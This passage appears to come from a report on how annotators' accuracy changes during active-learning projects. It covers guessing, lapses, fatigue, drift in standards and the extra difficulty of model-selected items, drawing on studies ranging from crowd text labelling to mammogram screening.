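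This formula is also the chance-agreement term in Cohen's kappa, with the answer key as the second annotator. It also shows why using one value of c for everybody is a problem. An annotator who says "normal" whenever in doubt has a high chance of guessing right on normal emails and a low one on anomalies. *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (2024) points out that c is hard to estimate from the answers, since high ability and lucky guessing both produce many correct ones. Calculating the guess rate from the class mix and the annotator's own use of the labels is often better, but it is still approximate, because people may use the labels differently when guessing than when they know the answer.

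### How many labels the comparison needs

If an annotator gets 5 out of 10 labels right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their long-run accuracy is about 24 to 76 per cent (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The score is therefore compatible with guessing, respectable skill or being badly misled.

Telling an accuracy of 60 per cent from a guess rate of 50 takes far more labels. If a project accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent power), it needs

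n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

or about 190 labels. The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk and the 0.84 from the power. An annotator who labels 20 items a round would need almost ten rounds, during which both ability and difficulty could change. Telling 55 per cent from 50 would take about 780 labels, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

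Comparing two rounds takes more labels than comparing one score with a fixed baseline, because both scores are uncertain. A project would need about 390 labels in each round to detect a drop from 60 to 50 per cent, and about 190 labels on anchor items in each round to detect the rise from 81 to 91 per cent in the earlier example.

Ten annotators with four anchors each supply only 40 labels per round. Over ten rounds, the project could compare the first five with the last five, which gives 200 labels on each side. But averaging over five rounds would shrink a steady ten-point rise in accuracy to between five and six points. These figures also assume that every label is independent, but labels from the same person or on the same item are not.

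### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two classes apart from how willing they are to choose one of them. It uses the hit rate (the share of positives labelled "positive") and the false-alarm rate (the share of negatives labelled "positive"):

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. An annotator who ignores the content has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their sensitivity is 0 however often they say "positive". This makes sensitivity a better test for guessing than comparing accuracy with 50 per cent. A bias above 0 means the annotator is reluctant to say "positive".

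Here an annotator becomes more cautious about flagging emails but remains about as good at recognising anomalies:

| | Early rounds | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy if 60% are anomalies | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy if 10% are anomalies | 80% | 89% |

The same change of habit lowers accuracy in one set of emails and raises it in the other. Researchers also use these measures in vigilance experiments, where people watch for rare signals over long periods.

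The method needs an answer key and enough items of both classes. With three anomalies in a batch, the hit rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, and z has no finite value at 0 or 100. Sensitivity also falls when the items get harder, so a project still needs anchor items to tell whether the annotator has changed.

### Lapses on easy items

Even skilled people sometimes miss an item because their attention wandered or they clicked the wrong button. Psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical stimuli, calls these errors lapses. With two choices, people are right about half the time when they lapse, so *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* treats lapses as squeezing the accuracy curve from above:

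accuracy = (1 − lapse rate) × accuracy without lapses + lapse rate × 0.5

A lapse rate of 5 per cent therefore caps accuracy at 97.5 per cent, however easy the items are.

Lapses lower accuracy most on very easy items, which a loss of ability barely affects. Suppose an annotator gets 99 per cent of very easy items right and 63 per cent of hard ones. If they start lapsing on a fifth of all items, their accuracy falls to 89 per cent on the easy items and 61 per cent on the hard ones. If instead their ability drops by one unit in the response model, their accuracy falls to 98 per cent on the easy items and 56 per cent on the hard ones. A few very easy items in every batch, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* calls catch trials, can therefore reveal inattention.

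Mistakes on easy items aren't proof of lapses, however. They can also come from poor perception of the item, as *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes, or from the influence of earlier trials, as *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* describes. After twenty normal emails in a row, an annotator may expect the next one to be normal too. Shuffling the order and checking whether errors tend to follow runs of one label would help to expose this bias.

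According to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, leaving lapses out of a statistical model can make people's judgement look worse than it is, but including them can make poor judgement look like inattention. Catch trials reduce this problem because they measure the lapse rate separately.

### Tracing learning from one answer to the next

Tutoring software often follows students with Bayesian knowledge tracing. The method assumes that a person either knows a skill or doesn't, and uses four probabilities: that they know it at the start, that they learn it after an item, that they slip (know it but answer wrongly) and that they guess (don't know it but answer correctly). After a correct answer, the software updates its estimate:

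P(knows, given a correct answer) = P(knows) × (1 − slip) / [P(knows) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(knows)) × guess]

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an annotator knows how to spot a type of leak, and the slip probability is 10 per cent. If the guess probability is 20 per cent, one correct answer raises the estimate to 75 per cent. With two labels and a guess probability of 50 per cent, a correct answer raises it only to 55 per cent. The software then allows for the chance that the annotator has just learned the skill. If that chance is 10 per cent, the estimate rises from 55 to 59 per cent.

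The method needs each person's labels in the order they gave them, correct answers to score them against, and a list of which skill each item tests. Its standard form treats all items that test the same skill as equally hard and doesn't allow for forgetting. When queries get harder, it will tend to wrongly count the extra errors as slips or as a failure to learn. Applying it only to anchor items would avoid much of this problem, though there may be too few of them to estimate four probabilities for each person.

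### Very fast answers

Response times can reveal some guesses. If reading an email's subject line and attachment names takes at least five seconds, a labeller who answers after one second can't have read them. A project can set a minimum plausible time for each kind of item and check the labels given in less time.

Speed alone doesn't show that an annotator is guessing, because practised annotators can recognise obvious cases at a glance. The project should therefore check the accuracy of the fast labels. If it is close to the guess rate, the annotator was probably guessing. If it matches the accuracy of the slower labels, the annotator has probably just become quicker. This check misses annotators who guess slowly, for example after spending a minute on an item they can't work out.

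The test needs the time spent on each label, which *Maximizing Information Gain* did not have for the emails in its studies. Average times per round are not enough. The analysts in the eight-round study averaged about half a minute per email, but spending a minute on each of ten emails and three seconds on each of the other ten would give about the same average.

### Repeated items

Asking an annotator to label the same items twice can separate guesses from consistent mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answer to 40 per cent of the items and guesses at random between two labels for the rest. Their accuracy will be 40 + 30 = 70 per cent, and they will repeat their own label on about 70 per cent of the items. A colleague with the same accuracy who repeats 95 per cent of their labels has a consistent misunderstanding rather than a habit of guessing, and clearer instructions might correct it.

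Guessing produces some consistency by chance, just as it produces some agreement between two people. A guesser who says "normal" 90 per cent of the time will give the same label to 82 per cent of items when labelling them a second time.

The repeats have to come far enough apart for people to forget their first answers. Chew and colleagues analysed a data set in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Errors varied much less between the two occasions than between items (standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale). This suggests that the annotators were fairly stable, but two occasions give only a rough estimate. The task also changed, from choosing a label to judging labels with explanations, so the difference between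 occasions doesn't only reflect changes in the people.

### Agreement with peers

Without an answer key, a project can compare annotators with each other. An annotator whose labels match those of reliable colleagues no more often than chance is probably guessing. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) describes GLAD, a method that estimates the true labels, the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties together. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) found gains from such models only when each item had enough labels.

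Agreement between annotators is a poor way to tell skill from guessing when accuracy is low. If two annotators have the same accuracy A on two balanced classes and make mistakes independently, they agree on a share A² + (1 − A)² of the items. At 90 per cent accuracy they agree on 82 per cent, but at 60 per cent accuracy they agree on only 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Telling 52 from 50 per cent agreement would take about 4,900 items labelled by both annotators.

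Measuring difficulty by disagreement is also partly circular. In the sentence data, Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, which in their model means an error rate of roughly 35 per cent instead of 6. But they used the annotations to identify the ambiguous items, and they counted departures from the consensus as errors. If a whole team stopped paying attention, its disagreements would make the items look harder.

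When reviewers score some of the same items, comparing their scores can reveal a change that the raw scores hide. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied human ratings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. The raw scores showed almost no trend from March to August 2026, but a stricter reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the system had improved by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. They could make this adjustment because the first reviewer scored every batch and both reviewers scored the batches from May onwards.

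Even extensive overlap can't reveal a change that all reviewers share. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers had grown more lenient at the same rate, the result would have looked the same as an improvement in the AI system. Common rater models also treat a person's strictness and consistency as independent of what they have already rated, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions. To detect a shared change, a project needs items with trusted answers.

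### The pattern each cause should leave

No single measure can identify the cause of a fall in accuracy, but several together can rule some causes out. The table shows the pattern to expect when one cause acts alone, assuming the anchor items cover a range of difficulty and annotators don't remember them. Confidence is the least dependable column, because people may not notice that they are doing worse. Annotators may also show several patterns at once, such as learning over the weeks while tiring within each session.

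| Cause | Accuracy on queries | Confidence | Response time | Accuracy on anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder queries | Falls | Falls if the annotator notices | Usually longer | Unchanged |
| Learning | Rises, or falls less than difficulty alone would predict | Usually rises | Usually shorter | Rises |
| Fatigue | Falls | May fall | Often longer or more erratic | Falls, then recovers after a break |
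| Drift in standards | Rises or falls, depending on the class mix | Little change | Little change | Changes, with one label becoming more common |
| Guessing because queries are too hard | Falls towards the guess rate | Low if the annotator is aware of it | Short or long | Unchanged, with easy anchors still correct |
| Guessing because the annotator has stopped trying | Falls towards the guess rate | Unrelated to difficulty | Very short, even on hard items | Falls towards the guess rate, even on easy anchors |
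| A different mix of classes in the queries | Rises or falls if the annotator favours one label | Little change | Little change | Unchanged if their class mix stays the same |

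## What happens to labels when the model picks the hard items

Uncertainty sampling favours items near the boundary between two classes, because their labels show most precisely where the boundary lies. If people find the same items hard, the labels that would help the model most are also the ones most likely to be wrong. How much this matters depends on how sharply human accuracy drops near the boundary.

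### When errors cluster near the boundary

Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, calculated how fast a model can improve with and without choosing its own queries. In their simplest case, each item has a score between 0 and 1 (how suspicious an email looks, for example), and every item above an unknown threshold belongs to the positive class. Labels become less reliable near the threshold, roughly according to

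P(correct label) = 0.5 + c × distance^(κ − 1)

where distance is how far the item lies from the threshold and c is a constant. The noise parameter κ, which has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa, describes how reliability falls off. If κ is 1, labels are equally reliable however close the item is to the threshold. If κ is 2 and c is 1, accuracy falls in a straight line, from 90 per cent at a distance of 0.4 to 60 per cent at 0.1 and 51 per cent at 0.01. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most relevant case in practice, because small errors in measuring the items would blur the boundary in this way.

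A model's excess error is the error it makes beyond what the best possible classifier would make. As the number of labels n grows, the excess error shrinks in proportion to

- n^(−κ/(2κ − 2)) with the best active strategy, if κ is above 1
- n^(−κ/(2κ − 1)) with randomly chosen items

For κ = 2, the excess error falls as 1/n with active learning and as 1/n^(2/3) with random items. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many labels with active learning and about 32 times as many with random items.

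A rough calculation shows where the two rates come from. Suppose the model has to find the threshold to within a distance d. Labels at that distance are correct with probability 0.5 + d, and distinguishing them from coin flips takes a number of labels proportional to 1/d² (about 190 at a distance of 0.1 and 780 at 0.05). An active learner can request nearly all its labels near that distance, so the total number it needs, n, also grows as 1/d². A threshold that is off by d puts a share d of the items in the wrong class, but even the best classifier does little better than chance on those items, so the excess error is only about d² and shrinks as 1/n. With random items, only a share of the labels proportional to d falls close enough to the threshold to help, so the model needs a number of labels roughly proportional to 1/d³, which gives the slower rate.

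The table shows how the advantage changes with κ. The accuracy column assumes that labels are perfect at a distance of 0.5.

| κ | Accuracy at a distance of 0.1 | Labels needed to cut excess error to a tenth, active | Labels needed, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72% | 4.6 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 2 | 60% | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 4 | 50.4% | 32 times as many | 56 times as many |
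| 10 | 50.0% | 63 times as many | 79 times as many |

When κ is 1, an active learner's error falls exponentially, even if many labels are wrong. Evenly spread mistakes therefore harm active learning much less than mistakes clustered near the boundary. If people are close to guessing over a wide region around the boundary, choosing the queries brings almost no benefit.

These rates describe the best possible strategy, and uncertainty sampling can do worse. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) shows that some kinds of noise can trap learners that rely on uncertainty. This makes sense because a region with random labels looks uncertain however many labels it receives. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) reports that an active learner should give up on regions where two labels are about equally good, but can't efficiently recognise them.

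The theory also assumes that each label is right at least half the time and that mistakes are independent, so collecting more labels in the same place averages the mistakes out. Averaging doesn't help with items that most people get wrong, such as the world-news story that nine out of ten crowd workers filed under "Business".

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated labelling errors in three public data sets, either spreading them evenly or placing most of them on hard items, then trained classifiers on up to 120 labels. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the learning curve. On breast tumour data, errors on hard items reduced this lead by about a point more than evenly spread errors did, at overall error rates from 2.5 to 20 per cent. On banknote and telescope data, Uy found no clear difference between the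 two error patterns. Uncertainty sampling kept an average lead on all three data sets even when 30 per cent of the labels in the pool were wrong.

Uncertainty sampling could suffer because it collects more wrong labels, or because a wrong label near the boundary does more harm than one elsewhere. Uy compared the two kinds of error with the number of wrong labels held about equal, and found no sign of extra harm near the boundary. On the telescope data, errors on hard items were less harmful at two of the error rates. The results fit the simpler explanation that the number of wrong labels matters more than their position, but don't prove it. The simulation also used another model to decide which items were hard, so it doesn't show whether people would make mistakes on the same items.

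### Letting annotators skip an item

An annotator who doesn't know the answer could say so instead of guessing. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, worked out how much this would help. For example, two annotators might each know the answer to 10 per cent of the items at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold, 1 per cent at 0.01, and so on. When they don't know, one flips a coin and the other abstains.

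At a distance of 0.1, the annotator who abstains answers only one query in ten, but always correctly, so about ten queries are enough to show which side of the threshold the items are on. The coin-flipper answers every query with 55 per cent accuracy, so it takes hundreds of labels to distinguish its answers from chance. In general, finding the threshold ten times more precisely takes about ten times as many queries with the abstaining annotator and a hundred times as many with the coin-flipper. Yan and colleagues explain that abstentions, unlike wrong labels, can't mislead the model.

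Abstentions can also show where the boundary is. Yan and colleagues' method tracks an interval that should contain the threshold, and repeatedly queries items a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it. If annotators abstain clearly more often at the halfway point than at the one-quarter point, the threshold must be closer to the halfway point, and the method discards the first quarter of the interval. It does the same if most labels at the one-quarter point are negative. The method doesn't require advance knowledge of how often annotators abstain or make mistakes.

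Abstentions help the model find the boundary only if people abstain more often the closer an item is to it. If people skip 68 per cent of the items everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the skipped items don't show where in that range the boundary lies. People must also recognise when they don't know the right label.

Crowd workers seem to be poor at this, or reluctant to admit it. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, workers could enter a zero if they were unsure:

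| | News topics | Financial complaints | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 74% | 79% | 57% |
| Items skipped | 3% | 8% | 3% |

The workers got about four in ten of the film genres wrong but skipped only 3 per cent. Three data sets are too few to show that people skip less when they are less accurate, but the option to skip didn't prevent most of the mistakes.

### Two astrophysics students and 1,000 sentences

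Items that are hard for a model are not necessarily hard for people. To measure the overlap, researchers need human labels for items that are easy for the model as well as hard ones.

In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (2005), Hachey, Alex and Becker studied how labels change when the model picks the hard items. Two doctoral students in astrophysics marked four types of phrase in the abstracts of radio astronomy papers: names of instruments, names of celestial objects, types of object (such as "starburst galaxies") and features of a spectrum (such as "broad emission lines"). Both students marked the same 1,000 randomly chosen sentences.

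Hachey and colleagues measured how informative each sentence was by training two models on different features of the text and comparing their predictions. The more the models disagreed, the more useful a label should be for training. One measure averaged the disagreement over all the words in a sentence, another used the highest disagreement on any single word, and a third compared the phrases the two models marked. The table shows how each measure was related to the students' agreement and to the time they took per token (a word or punctuation mark).

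| Correlation with model disagreement | Average over words | Highest word | Marked phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students, all sentences | −0.090 | −0.145 | −0.143 |
| Agreement, without sentences both left unmarked | −0.042 | −0.092 | −0.101 |
| Time per word, all sentences | 0.157 | −0.009 | 0.082 |
| Time per word, without sentences both left unmarked | 0.216 | −0.007 | 0.106 |

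The students agreed less on sentences that the models disagreed on. With 1,000 sentences, even a correlation of −0.09 would arise by chance only about once in 250 attempts. But the relationship is weak, since a correlation of −0.145 means model disagreement accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the students' agreement. The students had little trouble with most of the sentences that the models disagreed on.

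Sentences with high average disagreement took longer to label per word, but those with a single very divisive word did not. Hachey and colleagues used the average to select sentences in their live experiment, and it was the measure with the weakest link to agreement. Once they left out the sentences without any marked phrases, the correlation of −0.042 could easily have been chance.

Part of the lower agreement came from a change in the mix of phrases. Among the 100 sentences with the highest average disagreement, about 16 per cent of the students' markings didn't match, compared with 13.5 per cent in the full set. These sentences contained more spectral features, and in the full set the students disagreed on about 24 per cent of their markings of spectral features, compared with 9 per cent for types of object. Nearly all the mismatches were about where a phrase started or ended, or whether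 to mark it at all, so a clearer rule about boundaries might have prevented many of them.

Fatigue can't explain these results. The students labelled randomly chosen sentences, and the researchers ranked the sentences by model disagreement only afterwards. Sentences the models disagreed on were therefore about as likely to come early as late, so any tiredness, practice or change in standards should have affected them as much as the other sentences. But in a live active-learning project, the hardest sentences may all come after the annotators have been working for weeks.

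However, because the sentences were sorted after labelling, the students met the difficult ones scattered among ordinary ones, so the comparison can't show how people cope with one difficult sentence after another. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, and with only two annotators, personal habits could have shaped the result.

Active learning still saved work. In the live experiment, the same students labelled batches of 50 sentences that the models had selected. The resulting model scored 76 out of 100 after about 24,000 words, 38.5 per cent fewer than the roughly 39,000 needed with random selection. Each selected word would have had to take over 60 per cent longer to label to cancel out this saving. In the 1,000 sentences, the average time per word for the most divisive sentences differed by less than half from the average for the whole set.

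### Replaying the choices with crowd labels

The crowd study used a similar design in 2026, with more annotators and a modern language model. Nine or ten workers each labelled all 3,000 texts in a data set before any model selected anything. The researchers then replayed active learning by looking up a randomly chosen worker's label for each query. From the average numbers of queries and correct labels per batch, the shares of correct labels were:

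| How the items were selected | News topics | Financial complaints | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| By uncertainty (entropy) | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| By variety (Coreset) | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| By uncertainty and variety together (BADGE) | 71% | 73% | 57% |

In all three data sets, the share of correct labels was 5 to 7 percentage points lower with uncertainty sampling than with random selection. The workers had finished labelling before the selection began, so fatigue can't explain this difference either. This evidence is more direct than the students' agreement because it compares the labels with an answer key. It isn't conclusive, since the results varied considerably from batch to batch and the paper reports no significance test for these differences.

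Adding variety seems to have removed the drop in label quality. The active learning method BADGE favours items that would change the model a lot, but it also spreads each batch across different kinds of item. Its queries were about as easy to label as random ones, so a project may be able to avoid the lowest-quality labels without giving up active learning.

*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) examined how training on difficult items affects a model that finds descriptions of treatments in medical abstracts. With labels from crowd workers, a model trained on random abstracts scored 2 per cent higher than one trained on difficult abstracts. When experts labelled the same kinds of abstract, the gap was less than 1 per cent. Wrong labels may therefore have caused more than half of the 2 per cent gap, and the rest could be because the difficult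 abstracts were unrepresentative.

The same kind of selection occurs when a language model does most of the labelling. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that researchers may have people label a larger share of the texts that the model is unsure about. They then treat the human labels as correct when checking the model. If people are less accurate on those texts, their labels will be least reliable where the project depends on them most.

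A lower score on hard items doesn't always mean that people made mistakes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that most methods for imperfect annotators still assume each item has one true label. But a film can be both a comedy and a drama, so two careful people may reasonably choose different genres.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Some projects ask people to write the hard items themselves. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, paid crowd workers to write questions about a short passage and highlight the answer. The team kept a question only if a model's answer clearly differed from the highlighted one. They ran the task three times, each time with a stronger model, and then asked other people to answer the questions.

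| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score on ordinary questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that defeated the model | 59% | 47% | 44% |
| Questions that at least one of three people answered as the writer did | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| Human score on the questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The scores in the first and last rows measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100. People scored about five points lower on the questions the strongest model got wrong than on those the weakest model got wrong. The share of answers that matched exactly did not fall steadily, at 63, 64 and 59 per cent.

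This suggests that as models improve, the questions they get wrong are increasingly ones that people also find hard. A weak model fails on many questions that people find easy, and fewer of these failures remain in a stronger model. In active learning, the model improves from round to round, so later queries could become harder for people even if the annotators didn't change.

The human scores may also have dropped because more of the expected answers were wrong. Examples on which the writer and the model disagree include the writer's mistakes as well as the model's. Suppose writers always make 5 mistakes in 100 examples. If the model is wrong on 20 others, the writers' mistakes are 5 of the 25 disagreements, or 20 per cent. If a better model is wrong on only 5 others, the writers' mistakes are 5 of the 10 disagreements, or 50 per cent.

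The figures in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) fit this pattern. Writers received a passage and had to write a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, according to the passage. If the model misclassified the statement, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers retrained the model after each round and used the stronger version in the next.

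| Share of all statements | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Checkers confirmed the writer's label | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Checkers did not confirm it | 11.4% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Confirmed cases as a share of disagreements | 62% | 49% | 49% |

Confirmed model errors fell by more than half between the first and last rounds, but unconfirmed ones fell by only about a fifth, so about half of the apparent model errors in the later rounds were unconfirmed, compared with 38 per cent in the first. This could have happened without the writers becoming less accurate. The rounds also differed in other ways. The team raised the pay, allowed more attempts after the first round and added news and fiction in the third. However, the confirmed share was also low, at 47 per cent, for third-round statements about Wikipedia passages,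 the only source used in the first two rounds.

Checking kept the quality of the labels that passed fairly steady. In the development and test sets, which contained only confirmed examples, agreement corrected for chance fell only from 0.72 to 0.69 and then 0.68 across rounds. A language expert found ambiguous or debatable labels in 3 to 4 per cent of a sample from each round. Agreement on examples that passed checking is a poor measure of how often people made mistakes beforehand, so a project should also report how many examples failed.

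Ordinary uncertainty sampling avoids this problem because it selects items before anyone labels them. The problem would return if a project rechecked or kept only the labels that contradict the model.

### Starting with easy items

Harder items don't necessarily get worse labels if annotators have time to learn. Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, proposed ordering a fixed set of items from easy to hard so that annotators learn the task as they go. They estimated difficulty either from simple properties of the text, such as sentence length, or from a model that predicts how long the next item will take to label.

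In a user study, 40 volunteers matched tweets about Covid-19 to the misconception each tweet fitted best. A simple easy-to-hard order significantly reduced the total time, and label quality remained high. Everyone labelled the same tweets, so the difference in time came from the order, not the overall difficulty. The study collected only 2,400 labels, about 60 per person, so it shows that rising difficulty can work over a short task but doesn't show whether it would work over weeks.

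An easy-to-hard order suits the difficulty to the annotator, whereas uncertainty sampling chooses items to improve the model and may give a beginner the most confusing ones first. Active learning could combine the two by giving new annotators some easy items before the model's queries, although labelling those easy items would do little to improve the model.

Gravity Spy, a volunteer project, builds this kind of training into the work. Volunteers sort images of "glitches", bursts of noise that interfere with the search for gravitational waves. A Zooniverse blog post describes four levels, with 2, 6, 10 and 22 possible classes. Beginners see glitches that the computer can classify confidently, and volunteers at higher levels see the ambiguous ones. *Gravity Spy* (2016) describes the project's original design, which also mixes in images with known labels that can serve as anchor items.

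Raw accuracy at different levels would be a poor measure of what the volunteers have learned. Someone choosing at random among equally common classes would be right 50 per cent of the time at the first level and less than 5 per cent at the fourth. The volunteers who reach the fourth level may also have been better or more motivated from the start.

Besides sorting images into existing classes, some volunteers with suitable training and tools have identified new types of glitch about as well as experts, according to *Gravity Spy* (2023). The project has since begun giving them more complicated data, including signals from other monitors at the detector, so they can help find out what causes the glitches.

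## Fatigue when difficulty stays the same

In the astrophysics sentences and the replayed crowd labels, annotators met hard and easy items throughout their work, so any tiredness affected both about equally. To measure fatigue, researchers need people to work for a long time on items that get no harder. Laboratory experiments that do this usually find a decline within half an hour. Work records, some covering months, mostly show a small decline or none. The two kinds of study differ in their tasks and in who is still working at the last measurement.

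### The vigilance decrement

Psychologists call the fall in performance during long monitoring tasks the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) traces the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch. In later experiments by the psychologist N. H. Mackworth, air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also fell after half an hour. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

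Someone who reports fewer signals late in a session may have become more reluctant to say "yes", lost sensitivity or started to lapse more often.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated these by comparing whole response curves from the first and last parts of a visual task. Such a curve shows how often people say "yes" at each signal strength, and each mechanism changes its shape differently. In this made-up example, strength 0 is the point at which a fresh observer says "yes" half the time:

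| Share of "yes" responses at signal strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh observer | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| More reluctant | 1% | 7% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| Less sensitive | 8% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| Lapses on a tenth of trials and says "no" | 2% | 14% | 45% | 76% | 90% |

The less sensitive observer and the inattentive one look the same at strength 1, but at strength 3 only the inattentive one misses many signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes among 99 young adults.

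Later studies give stronger evidence for reluctance and lapses than for a loss of sensitivity. An online replication by Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of more reluctance, but very little evidence that sensitivity fell. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, had a similar result. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* extends the finding to 553 people who did a different task.

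Some apparent losses of sensitivity may be measurement artefacts. Suppose an observer detects 80 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of non-signals. If the observer becomes more reluctant to report a signal but stays equally sensitive, these rates might fall to 63 and 0.5 per cent. Among 100 non-signals, false alarms would drop from two to one or none, a change too small to measure. Only the hit rate would seem to have fallen, so the observer would appear less sensitive.

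*The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that avoided this problem. People watched for words that named four-legged creatures, and one group also saw words for other creatures, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers compared the targets with only these other creature words, people still became more reluctant to report a target, but their sensitivity did not decline.

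Most vigilance tasks test perception, whereas labelling an email requires judgement. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to labelling. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, participants saw four numbers that stood for activity on a computer network, and pressed a key if the numbers as a whole looked like an attack. One trial in five was an attack. Between the first and last four minutes, the estimated lapse rate of the 180 people in the analysis rose from 5 to 7 per cent. But participants also became more precise at judging the average of the four numbers, presumably through practice. The hit and false-alarm rates each fell by only about one percentage point, which could have been due to chance.

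A rise in lapses of that size would barely affect the accuracy of a set of labels. If an annotator is 90 per cent accurate when attentive and 50 per cent accurate during a lapse, raising the lapse rate from 5 to 7 per cent lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A longer session could lower it more.

### Mammograms in forward and reverse order

In England, two specialists independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They read the mammograms in batches, typically of about 35 women. If readers tire, both will be least accurate near the end of the batch and may miss the same cancers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy in which the second reader works through the batch in the opposite order. The trial covered 46 screening centres,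 360 readers and 1,194,147 women.

| | Both readers in the same order | Readers in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences was significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is a gain of about one per 2,500, so a gain as large as one per 2,000 is unlikely.

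The trial also showed how each reader's decisions changed during a batch. For every batch, software randomly chose whether a reader went forwards or backwards through the list, so the women at the top of the list were about as likely to come last as first. This removed the link between difficulty and time that makes ordinary active learning hard to interpret.

The odds that a reader would detect a cancer were almost the same for the first and fortieth women in a batch (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05), but the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent. Readers became more reluctant to flag a case, as people do in vigilance experiments, but nearly all the women they stopped recalling were healthy.

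### Up to 200 women without a break

A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes to read, which may be too short for a decline to appear. But many readers did several batches in a row, and the 2024 analysis used these longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted how many women each reader had examined since their last gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions. They also included cancers found within three years after screening, so they could count missed cancers as well as detected ones.

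| Women examined since the last break | 1 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women the reader would recall | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 74 seconds | 61 seconds | 55 seconds |

Readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and their detection of cancer did not change significantly. The paper concludes that their overall accuracy improved, but this measure mostly reflects how they classified healthy women, because only about 1 per cent of the women had cancer.

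The odds of detecting a cancer did not change significantly as more women were examined, but the data are also compatible with a serious decline. For every five women examined, the odds were multiplied by 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. This compounds to a decline of about 4 per cent over 100 women and 8 per cent over 200. The interval for 200 women runs from a decline of about 21 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent.

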